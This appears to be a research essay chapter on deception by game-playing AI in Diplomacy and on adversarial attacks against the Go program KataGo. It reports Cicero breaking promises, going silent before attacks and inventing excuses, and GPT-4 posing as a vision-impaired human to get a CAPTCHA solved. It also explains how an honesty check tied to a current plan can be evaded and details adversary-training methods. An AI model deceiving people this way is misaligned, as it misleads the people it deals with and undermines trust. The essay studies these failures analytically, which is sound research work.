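Diplodocus, Meta's program for Diplomacy without messages, is a clearer example of deception without words. Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues about a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres early, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical use, and he took these moves as an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had told no lie and made no explicit commitment. Under Park and colleagues' definition, its moves would count as deception if it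 regularly used them this way, but one game cannot show that it did.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* separates deceptive programs that learn by trial and error that a trick works from those that reason about what their opponent will infer. It mentions Cicero as a program that hides information without an explicit model of its opponent. That description is debatable, because Cicero predicts other players' orders and has a filter that estimates how a message would change those orders.

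The rules of a game also affect how to judge a false promise. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), language models exchange one short message before each round of a repeated game. Their instructions state that either side may act differently from what it said. Diplomacy players know the same is true of their game. Such a warning makes a false promise less blameworthy, but a player can still believe the promise and lose because of it.

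### A formal test of a promise

Wongkamjan and colleagues turned the idea of a broken commitment into a test that a computer can run. Let *a* be an order that one player has told another they will give, and let *A* be the full set of orders that the first player finally submits. Then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \notin A \\ 0 & \text{if } a \in A \end{cases}$$

A result of 1 means a broken commitment. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment to carry it out.

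In their example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and England has one in Norway. England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, from where it could later take St Petersburg from Russia, and promises to support the move. Germany agrees, so *a* is the order "fleet Skagerrak to Sweden".

- If Germany submits that order, the result is 0.
- If Germany attacks England in Norway instead, *a* is missing from its orders and the result is 1.
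- If Germany sends the fleet to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England, the result is also 1.

Germany may have meant no harm in the last case, but Wongkamjan and colleagues still treat it as deception because England may have used its fleet to support a move that never happened. They check England's promise the same way, and it passes if the fleet in Norway gives the support.

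They define persuasion similarly, using the orders each player planned before the talking began. If Germany had planned to sail to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, that counts as persuasion. The test cannot show whether Germany would have changed its plan anyway.

### How Meta tried to keep Cicero honest

Park and colleagues quote Meta's aim that Cicero should be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and a developer's claim that it would "never intentionally backstab" an ally. Zijlstra says honesty also made strategic sense. Players should lie sparingly, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust them later.

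Cicero learned to write messages from human games, which contain many lies. Suppose a player promised support and then attacked. If Meta had labelled the promise with the attack that followed, the language model would have learned to promise support whenever Cicero planned to attack.

Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by training a separate model to infer a player's orders from the conversation, using only turns in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. When a player promises support, this model labels the message with the promised support, even if the player later attacked. In a small test, 97% of its labels fitted the message, compared with 77% for a simpler method. The language model therefore learned to promise support when the plan it receives includes support. During a game, that plan contains the orders Cicero currently intends to give.

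This mechanism ties messages to Cicero's real plan only for the current turn, because the planned orders for later turns come from a model that imitates people. It also can't check statements about anything other than orders, because it has nothing to compare them with.

### What the game records contain

Park and colleagues read transcripts of Cicero's games and found several kinds of deception that Meta's paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.

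In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of units, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the second-place player. In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.

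In the strangest example, a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that one reason for keeping Cicero anonymous was to find out whether it could pass as a person. The experiment depended on players believing that Cicero was human, and the excuse strengthened that false belief.

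Zijlstra describes another excuse that Cicero used quite often. When an ally proposed something that did not fit its plan, Cicero sometimes stopped replying. On the next turn it sent an apology, saying that it had not seen the message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave this as an honest mistake, unless Cicero used the excuse repeatedly on the same person.

Apologies may also help players in human games. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that players who apologised in a given year tended to gain slightly more supply centres that year, with a correlation of 0.18. But the gains may instead lead to the apologies, since a player who has just taken someone's centre has more to apologise for.

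### How sincere messages can lead to betrayal

Cicero can betray an ally even if every message it sent was true when it was sent, because it makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans to leave England alone this turn and tells England so. Germany then offers to join an attack on England. When Cicero replans, the attack has the higher expected score. Its earlier promise has little effect on the new plan, because Cicero gives human habits little weight when choosing its own orders and doesn't account for the trust it will lose on later turns.

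Cicero's filters are now likely to discard an honest message to England because it would reveal the attack, and a false one because it would contradict the plan. Cicero therefore sends nothing, and England relies on a promise that no longer holds. Zijlstra saw Cicero stop writing to players once it had decided to attack them.

The table compares this explanation with the examples. Its third column is a judgement based on the known limits of Wongkamjan and colleagues' test, which looks for specific orders and checks only recent messages.

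| Example | False when sent? | Would the formal test catch it? | Does replanning explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to defend England in the North Sea | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Zone without units between France and England | Not necessarily | Probably not | Yes |
| Non-aggression agreement with Russia | Not necessarily | Probably not | Yes |
| Phone call with a girlfriend | Yes | No | No |
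| "Didn't see your message in time" | Yes | No | No |

Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind about the North Sea, since it had already arranged the attack with Germany when it made its promise to England. The order of the messages supports this. But the promise was about what France would do if someone invaded, not an order for the current turn, so Cicero may have produced it by imitating what people write in such positions. We can't tell from a transcript whether it did that or set out to trick England. A log of the plan behind each message would be better evidence.

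Imitation probably also explains the two excuses. They can still count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, which includes programs that spread false beliefs by imitating text. The apology for a missed message is the better example of a systematic pattern, because Cicero used it often and gained from it, while the phone call excuse may have appeared only once.

### Games against people who knew about Cicero

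Park and colleagues' examples show that Cicero can mislead people but not how often it does. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected better data on that question in 24 games against people who knew that programs were taking part. Each game had two to four human players, who together played for more than 200 hours across all the games.

Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. The researchers logged Cicero's plans too, but Cicero had no way to mark its own lies. The researchers therefore compared Cicero with people on broken commitments, which a program detected by translating messages into orders.

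| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages | Success rate of attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 53 of 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 of 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 63 of 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 35 of 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Cicero and the human players both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but when the recipient was human, the human players succeeded about twice as often as Cicero.

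Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but mainly because it sent more messages. In each game, a copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages and broke an average of 1.3 detected commitments, while a person sent about 107 and broke 1.4.

The detector also makes many mistakes. It had flagged 39 of the roughly 4,800 messages that experts checked. The experts agreed with only 20 of these and found eight cases that it had missed. With so few confirmed cases, we cannot tell whether the errors affect Cicero and people equally.

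People admitted to 318 lies, 273 of them to Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that lies to Cicero made up 3.7% of all human messages, compared with 0.6% for lies to other people. But people also sent more messages to Cicero, which explains part of the difference. They admitted lying in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people. The researchers suggest that people may have lied more to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

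Recipients flagged 14.4% of Cicero's messages as suspected lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. These figures are a better measure of distrust than of lying. In messages between people, recipients flagged 162 messages as lies and were right about five. They missed 40 of the 45 lies that senders had admitted.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero. Their F-score combines the share of a player's accusations that are correct with the share of programs the player finds, and a perfect score is 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. But in a game with three people, each person faces four programs and two humans, so a player who calls every opponent a program would score 0.80. The final score is therefore weak evidence that players could tell programs from people. Only 29% of survey responses agreed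 with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

### Reconciling the two accounts

The two sets of findings are compatible. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured promises about specific orders, which is where Meta's mechanism should work best. Most of Park and colleagues' examples concern alliances, later events or Cicero's supposed private life, where the mechanism offers little protection and Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector finds little. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector misses false offers of alliance. Neither the detector nor their definition of a lie covers a player who says nothing before attacking.

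Park and colleagues show that training for honesty did not prevent deception, but their examples are not enough to support calling Cicero an expert liar. They do not report how often Cicero deceived or compare it with human players. *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, by contrast, reports that Cicero is apparently more honest than most human players. It cites Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who helped develop Cicero and so is not a neutral judge. Goff suggests that the program became more honest as it improved, as strong human players do.

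### General-purpose language models in Diplomacy

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four general-purpose language models from 2025 kept their promises in eight games each as France. Their software described the board to the models in text and listed the legal moves.

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o read France's messages and sorted the promises in them into four types. If a message contained several possible promises, the researchers kept the one GPT-4o was most confident about. A second copy compared the promise with France's next orders and counted direct and indirect violations as well as failures to act.

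| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10% broken | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Defend or not attack | 19% | 34% | 29% | 49% |
| Join an attack | 60% | 62% | 78% | 62% |
| Support a unit | 66% | 74% | 76% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Kimi-K2 made more promises to attack, which all the models often broke, but this explains little of the gap. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

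These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, including the many that contain no promise. They also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Duffy and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three different randomness settings. The three sets of judgements agreed 84% of the time, but they could easily have contained the same mistakes because they all came from the same model.

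Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. But a model that plays badly could produce the same pattern. A player can often keep a promise of neutrality by leaving a unit where it is, and Mistral-Small originally ordered its units to hold 59% of the time. Supporting another unit requires a precise order, and the models often got these wrong. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid. So the models probably broke some promises while trying to keep them.

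### How much the instructions matter

The models played very differently depending on their instructions. Duffy and colleagues wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts, and in the last they claimed that holding never wins. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, another small model, won nine of ten games as France with the last prompt, up from three of ten before.

They did not report how these prompts affected promises. A model told that holding is useless might well break more promises of neutrality, so the rates in the table may reflect the prompt as much as the model. A fairer measure of a model's honesty would compare its promises under instructions that forbid deception, encourage it, or don't mention it.

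In a separate experiment, the researchers had various models play Turkey, which every other power considered an enemy, and told them to improve its relations by a particular method. Lies worked 11% of the time, and a command from a fake administrator worked 31% of the time. Because the researchers chose the methods, these rates measure how well deception works on request. They also depend as much on the victim, Mistral-Small, which played all the other powers. Other models may be harder to fool, although *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the hidden-role game Among Us, cites earlier evidence that reasoning models are often better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

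### From deception in games to deception elsewhere

Deception in Diplomacy is weak evidence that a program will deceive people in other settings. The rules allow false promises, a well-timed betrayal can win the game, and experienced players expect both. A person who bluffs at poker may be honest at work. A better test is a task in which nobody has agreed to be misled. In one case that Park and colleagues mention, OpenAI's GPT-4 claimed to be a human with a vision disability and persuaded a person to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

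The games are better evidence about how safeguards can fail. Cicero's developers wanted it to be honest, which also made strategic sense, and they checked its messages against its current plan. It still misled people by breaking promises, staying silent and inventing excuses. A program that negotiates contracts could have the same weakness if it checks each statement against its current plan but can change the plan without telling anyone.

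Deception also complicates premise 2, that a better planner wins with moves its opponents do not foresee. England did not foresee the attack in the North Sea because it believed a promise, and a weaker planner could have made the same promise. People missed 40 of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them, so a player does not need superhuman skill to hide a move by lying.

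## Searching for a weakness by training an opponent

A weaker player can also win without lying, by steering the game into positions that the stronger player misjudges. People had little success finding such positions against KataGo. The program has been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs use it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they began to report in 2022. They found these weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat KataGo.

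### How to train an adversary

The program under attack is the *victim*, and the program that learns to beat it is the *adversary*. The method changes ordinary self-play in five ways.

1. The victim's network stays frozen, so a trick that works in one game will work in the next.
2. The adversary can submit any position to the victim's network and see the result, but cannot read the network's internal settings. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has this much access.
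3. The adversary trains only on its own moves. If it also trained on the victim's moves, it would learn to imitate KataGo.
4. When the adversary looks ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies.
5. The adversary begins against weak versions of the victim and moves on to stronger ones as it improves.

The fourth change matters because the adversary wins by setting traps. The search chooses moves by the usual rule at the adversary's turns and draws them from KataGo's policy network at KataGo's turns. If it used the adversary's network at KataGo's turns, the simulated KataGo would avoid every trap the adversary had learned to set, and the search would rate those traps as useless.

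This prediction is imperfect because it assumes that KataGo plays without looking ahead. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of these turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The simpler prediction sometimes makes the adversary lose. In one set of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits per move, the adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that the adversary had reached a winning position in five of those. In all five, a more accurate simulation of KataGo led the adversary to the right move.

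The fifth change is to train the adversary against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. The adversary starts with random settings and would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, which would give it little to learn from. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so Wang and colleagues could start with early ones. In their longer training run, the adversary played 11 networks in turn, all without search, moving on each time it won more than half its games. It then faced the strongest network with two visits per move, then four, and eventually 131,072. The adversary's own network had six blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network.

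### Why the adversary should lose to amateurs

A program trained for longer than KataGo, or allowed to search more deeply, might beat it simply by being better at Go, so a win alone doesn't reveal a weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats easily.

Their adversaries pass this test. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both main adversaries. Members of the public played more than 2,300 games against the stronger one on the Go server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted that its human opponents would reply like KataGo. But a generally strong Go player would not need to predict its opponents' moves accurately to beat novices.

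How much training an adversary needs also matters. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is just as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest comparing programs by how much training it takes to exploit them.

### The passing attack

The first successful adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Without search, KataGo is roughly as good as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

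The attack exploits the way a game of Go ends. Players may pass when they see nothing left to gain, and two passes in a row end the game. People then agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. Programs usually play under rules that skip this discussion, so nearly every stone left on the board counts as alive. An empty area scores only if it borders stones of a single colour.

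The adversary secures a small corner and scatters stones through the area KataGo controls. A human opponent would regard these stones as dead. KataGo passes without capturing them, and the adversary passes too. The stones prevent much of KataGo's area from counting, so the adversary wins with its corner.

KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After its last move in each game, its value network gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

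One older KataGo network, playing without search, lost all its test games to an even cruder opponent, a program that chose legal moves at random.

A little search makes the trained attack much less effective. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to an adversary that did not model its search. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

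The rule created a new weakness. Sometimes the two players reach a standoff, called a *seki*, in which whoever moves first loses stones. Both should pass, but the rule forces KataGo to move. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat KataGo when the rule was in use but lost when it wasn't.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The new adversary learned a different way to win, which also worked when they removed the rule.

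Stones in Go never move once played. A group of connected stones stays on the board while it touches at least one empty point, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling all those points. Players therefore need to know whether a large group can connect to a safe one, or break out, before its empty points run out.

One game against KataGo with 1,600 visits per move shows how the attack works:

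1. Around move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounds it, and by ordinary standards the group is dead.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly builds a wall around the outside of the ring. This takes more than 100 moves, and KataGo does not respond to the danger.
4. Move 189 cuts off the ring's last escape. The ring is now trapped between the wall and the group inside it, and the adversary can capture it.

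KataGo had estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10 and held a huge lead until move 189. It could have saved the ring with a straightforward move just before then. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move.

The adversary took about 2,223 V100 days to train, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of games against KataGo with the passing rule and 4,096 visits. The table shows how the final version did against KataGo without the rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, and the last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the win rate.

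| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The last row represents 36 wins in 50 games. A quick approximation of its uncertainty is

$$0.72 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{50}} \approx 0.72 \pm 0.12$$

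The interval in the table comes from an exact calculation and is slightly wider. Even its lower end is above 50%, and an equally matched player would win 36 or more of 50 games only about 0.1% of the time, so the adversary almost certainly had a better than even chance of winning. But the difference between 82% and 72% could easily be luck, so these games do not show how much KataGo gains from the last tenfold increase in search.

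KataGo was also a little weaker in those games than it would normally be with ten million visits, because the researchers ran 1,024 search threads at once to finish the games in a reasonable time, which makes each visit less effective. Even so, they estimate that a few hundred visits are enough to make KataGo better than any human. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

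### Why more search did not solve the problem

Search can correct KataGo's mistake if it looks far enough ahead to find the capture. A Go expert selected ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them.

The adversary partly overcame this by setting traps that take longer to close. The gap between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture averaged 6.4 moves when KataGo used little search, and 8.4 when it used ten million visits against the fully trained adversary. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations KataGo has to examine. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

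Greater skill did not always protect KataGo either. As training went on, the adversary improved against stronger KataGo networks but began to lose more games to one of the earliest and weakest. When far ahead, this weak network often made unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some of these happened to protect the large group.

### What KataGo's network gets wrong

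In the games it loses to the cyclic attack, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In some games it swings wildly before settling. The adversary's estimate changes much more slowly.

To look for the source of the error, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The difference did not affect who was winning or the best move, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. The closed ring itself seems to cause the error.

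KataGo's network processes a position in about 40 layers. In layer 26, each of 256 channels holds one number for every point on the board. When the ring closed, the numbers in two or three of these channels changed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with one that KataGo's developers had retrained on ring positions. These channels are probably involved in the error, but it may begin in an earlier layer, because the two networks already differ noticeably around layer 21.

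David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network may judge whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone to add up the group's neighbouring empty points. Around a ring, the information could keep circulating, so the network would count the same points several times. This would explain why KataGo treats a trapped ring as very safe, but the comparisons do not test it directly. Rings are also rare in normal play, so self-play gave the network few chances to correct the error.

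### Attacks on other programs and by human players

Wang and colleagues also tried the cyclic adversary against two other superhuman Go programs without further training. It won eight of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and five of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Even a few wins are striking, because the best human players almost never beat these programs. The win rates were probably low because the adversary depends heavily on predicting its opponent's moves, and its search still modeled KataGo's replies.

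People can adapt the strategy more easily. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the research team. That is a 93% win rate, but with so few games the true rate could be as low as 68%. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

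Pelrine even won after giving the KGS program three, five and then nine handicap stones. Nine stones are worth about 110 points by the calculation that values two at 19.5. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo with ordinary play, but he received two stones.

Other people have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Several networks therefore share the weakness, and people can exploit it without memorising an exact sequence of moves. They had lacked the idea of making a ring, which they learned from the trained adversary's games.

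### The expectation that strong play becomes transitive

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play. Among the strongest players, results should therefore depend mostly on skill and very little on style.

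Czarnecki and colleagues prove part of this account mathematically, by showing that Go has a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Two players could use their first stones as a code to identify themselves, then play to win or lose according to a table they had memorised. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle. These strategies are weak, so the proof supports the wide middle of the spinning top but not its narrow point.

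The evidence for the narrow point comes from experiments in which the researchers created about 1,000 players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead and which random choices it made. They found the expected shape, but they tested Go only on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Later studies found a similar shape in larger games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used game records from the websites Lichess and FICS, and *JiangJun* (2023) used real-world data on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

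The cyclic adversary does not fit the simplest form of the theory, in which every strategy at one level of skill beats every strategy at a lower level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Under that theory, all three would have to be at the same level, although KataGo's rating is far above the others'.

The experiments' findings could still hold for ordinary players. The people and programs sampled had general playing styles, and none had trained for a million games to beat one particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues recognised that training could produce programs that beat a chosen opponent but are otherwise weak. They noted that human players had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

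The theory may still be right, because KataGo may not be close enough to perfect play for the cycles to disappear. A program can be far better than any human and still make serious mistakes. But nobody knows how far any Go program is from perfect play, so the theory gives little reason to assume that a particular one is safe.

### Objections to the result

Some people thought the passing attack relied on a technicality. KataGo can play under human rules, and a person might well pass in the same positions, expecting the opponent to agree that the scattered stones were dead. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the features that make KataGo follow human customs. KataGo lost under rules it had often played in training. The objection still limits how much the passing attack reveals about KataGo's skill, because the same mistake would rarely make it lose to a person. It does not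 apply to the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures the stones.

The same criticism applies to Timbers and colleagues' work on Go. They used a similar method to attack a copy of AlphaZero that they had trained, and the adversary learned to win at every amount of search they tested. It filled most of the board and induced AlphaZero to pass, while AlphaZero's value network predicted a certain win. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the study reports win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. Two teams had therefore found that Go programs misjudge when to pass, but the cyclic attack is stronger evidence of a flaw in how the programs play.

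Another objection is that the adversary had an unfair advantage, since it could consult KataGo's network without limit while KataGo could not learn in return. This access was important for finding the weakness. The adversary played about a million training games, and it did much worse against programs whose networks it could not consult. But Pelrine did not need the network to use the attack, so someone could find a weakness in a public program and use it against a private one that makes similar mistakes.

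The objection that all this concerns one game is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' adversary beat an early version of their program but failed against every version that had trained at least twice as long. They think it failed because it never won a game from which it could learn. Starting against easier opponents, as Wang and colleagues did, might have produced a different result. The chess program was also far from superhuman, so the adversary's failure does not show that strong chess programs are safe.

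Poker offers some evidence that the problem is wider. Timbers and colleagues mention an earlier method that exploits a surprising number of winners of an annual computer poker competition, even though it looks only a short way ahead and assumes simple play for the rest of the hand. The winning programs were not necessarily superhuman, so the comparison with KataGo is loose.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a different type of network, as well as versions of KataGo retrained to resist them. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that reasons as it does. If they are right, programs for other games could have similar weaknesses, because many of them also learn by self-play. But each game would need its own test, since a mistake about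 rings of stones has no obvious equivalent in chess or Stratego.

### What a similar test of Ataraxos would need

The main matches of the newer Stratego and Generals.io programs were against people, so they are weaker evidence about the worst case than the attacks on KataGo. Sokota and colleagues did invite Pim Niemeijer to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, and he won one of 20 games. His failure to find a reliable way to win is only weak evidence that none exists, since people had used KataGo for years without finding the cyclic attack.

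A trained adversary for Stratego would have to account for hidden pieces. Timbers and colleagues' method calculates the exact probability of everything the victim might be hiding. It worked in small games such as Liar's Dice, but a Stratego player can arrange 40 pieces in about 10<sup>33</sup> ways, far too many to track individually. An adversary could consider a sample of likely arrangements, as Ataraxos does in its own search, but it would then predict the victim's replies less accurately and might miss a weakness.

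The result would also be harder to interpret than in Go, because weak Stratego players sometimes beat strong ones by luck. A few wins by the adversary would prove little. Researchers would need a long series in which the adversary won clearly more than half the games, and then another in which it lost to ordinary players.

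## Repairing a weakness and testing the repair

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo to resist the cyclic attack. If the repair had worked completely, the weakness would be just a bug in some past versions of the program.

Testing a repair against the original adversary can be misleading, because a different strategy may work better against the repaired program. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the researchers who discovered the attack, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%), even without search. Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the adversary by continuing its training against that network. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games, even though KataGo now searched with 4,096 visits per move.

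A repair therefore has to hold against an adversary newly trained against the repaired program. This test can prove only that a repair has failed, because longer training might still produce a successful attack. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

### Three standards for a robust program

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested three defences and proposed three standards for judging them.

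A program has *human robustness* if it makes no losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. Suppose someone who knows how a game will end stops it at a chosen move and asks an amateur to take over for the program, without explaining why. The program fails if the amateur would consistently and deliberately turn the loss into a win. A beginner who captures stones for no good reason and happens to avoid the loss doesn't count.

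*Training-compute robustness* is the smallest amount of computation that produces a successful adversary. For a program π and a win rate *w*, it is

$$C_w(\pi) = \min\{\text{compute to train an adversary that wins at least a share } w \text{ of games against } \pi\}$$

The adversary is not allowed more computation per move than the program. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives only an upper limit on *C*. When *w* is one half, *C* cannot exceed the computation used to train the program, because repeating that training would produce an equal opponent. Tseng and colleagues therefore express the adversary's training computation as a share of the program's.

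*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more, compared with how quickly it overtakes a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the program needs more search to beat a weak adversary than to beat its copy, searching more is a poor way to correct its mistakes.

### Seeding self-play with ring positions

Wu's repair changed where some of KataGo's self-play games begin. At first, 0.08% of them started from positions he had written by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from there, so the results correct its evaluation of rings that ordinary self-play rarely produces. Online players found other ring positions, and the share of games that started from prepared positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

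The original adversary could no longer win a game. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned a cyclic adversary against successive KataGo networks over several months and tested it on the strongest one from December 2023. The adversary won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. They estimate that 64 visits are enough to make this network superhuman.

Their summary of the experiment gives a higher figure, a rise from 0% to 92% using 8% of the computation used for the defence, but does not state how much KataGo searched in those games.

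The new adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, while the original had used more varied shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeded positions had blocked many other versions of the attack.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to make rings. The new adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones.

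The attack uses a rule called *superko*, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. The adversary leaves a dead group inside KataGo's territory.
2. KataGo adds a stone beside one of its own there, for no benefit, and the adversary captures the pair.
3. KataGo would like to capture one stone back, but that would recreate the position before its gift, so superko forbids it.
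4. The adversary uses the extra time to give its group two *eyes*, which are separate enclosed spaces. An opponent cannot fill both at once, so the group can no longer be captured.

*Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. After move 263, the adversary had one eye at the top of the board, and offering more stones there would revive its group. KataGo did so at move 344, repeated the mistake on the left side at move 366, and lost the game as a result.

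In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer calls this a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The shape is common in real games and usually harmless, because superko almost never affects the best move. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though its input marks the moves that superko forbids. His best guess is that the network learned from the many harmless cases to ignore the rule.

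Search can correct a mistake this shallow more easily than a mistake about a ring, whose capture may lie much further ahead. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. The adversary won most of its games even when it used only 64 visits, so its wins in the main test, where it used 600 visits to KataGo's 512, don't seem to depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

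### Patching KataGo again

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all of its about 200 games against KataGo at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which learned to make a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network with 4,096 visits and 56% with 65,536. They stopped training before the adversary's results had levelled off, so longer training might have improved them.

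The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The share is this low because the fine-tuning started from an adversary that could already beat an earlier KataGo. It is 9% if the training of that adversary and the original is included.

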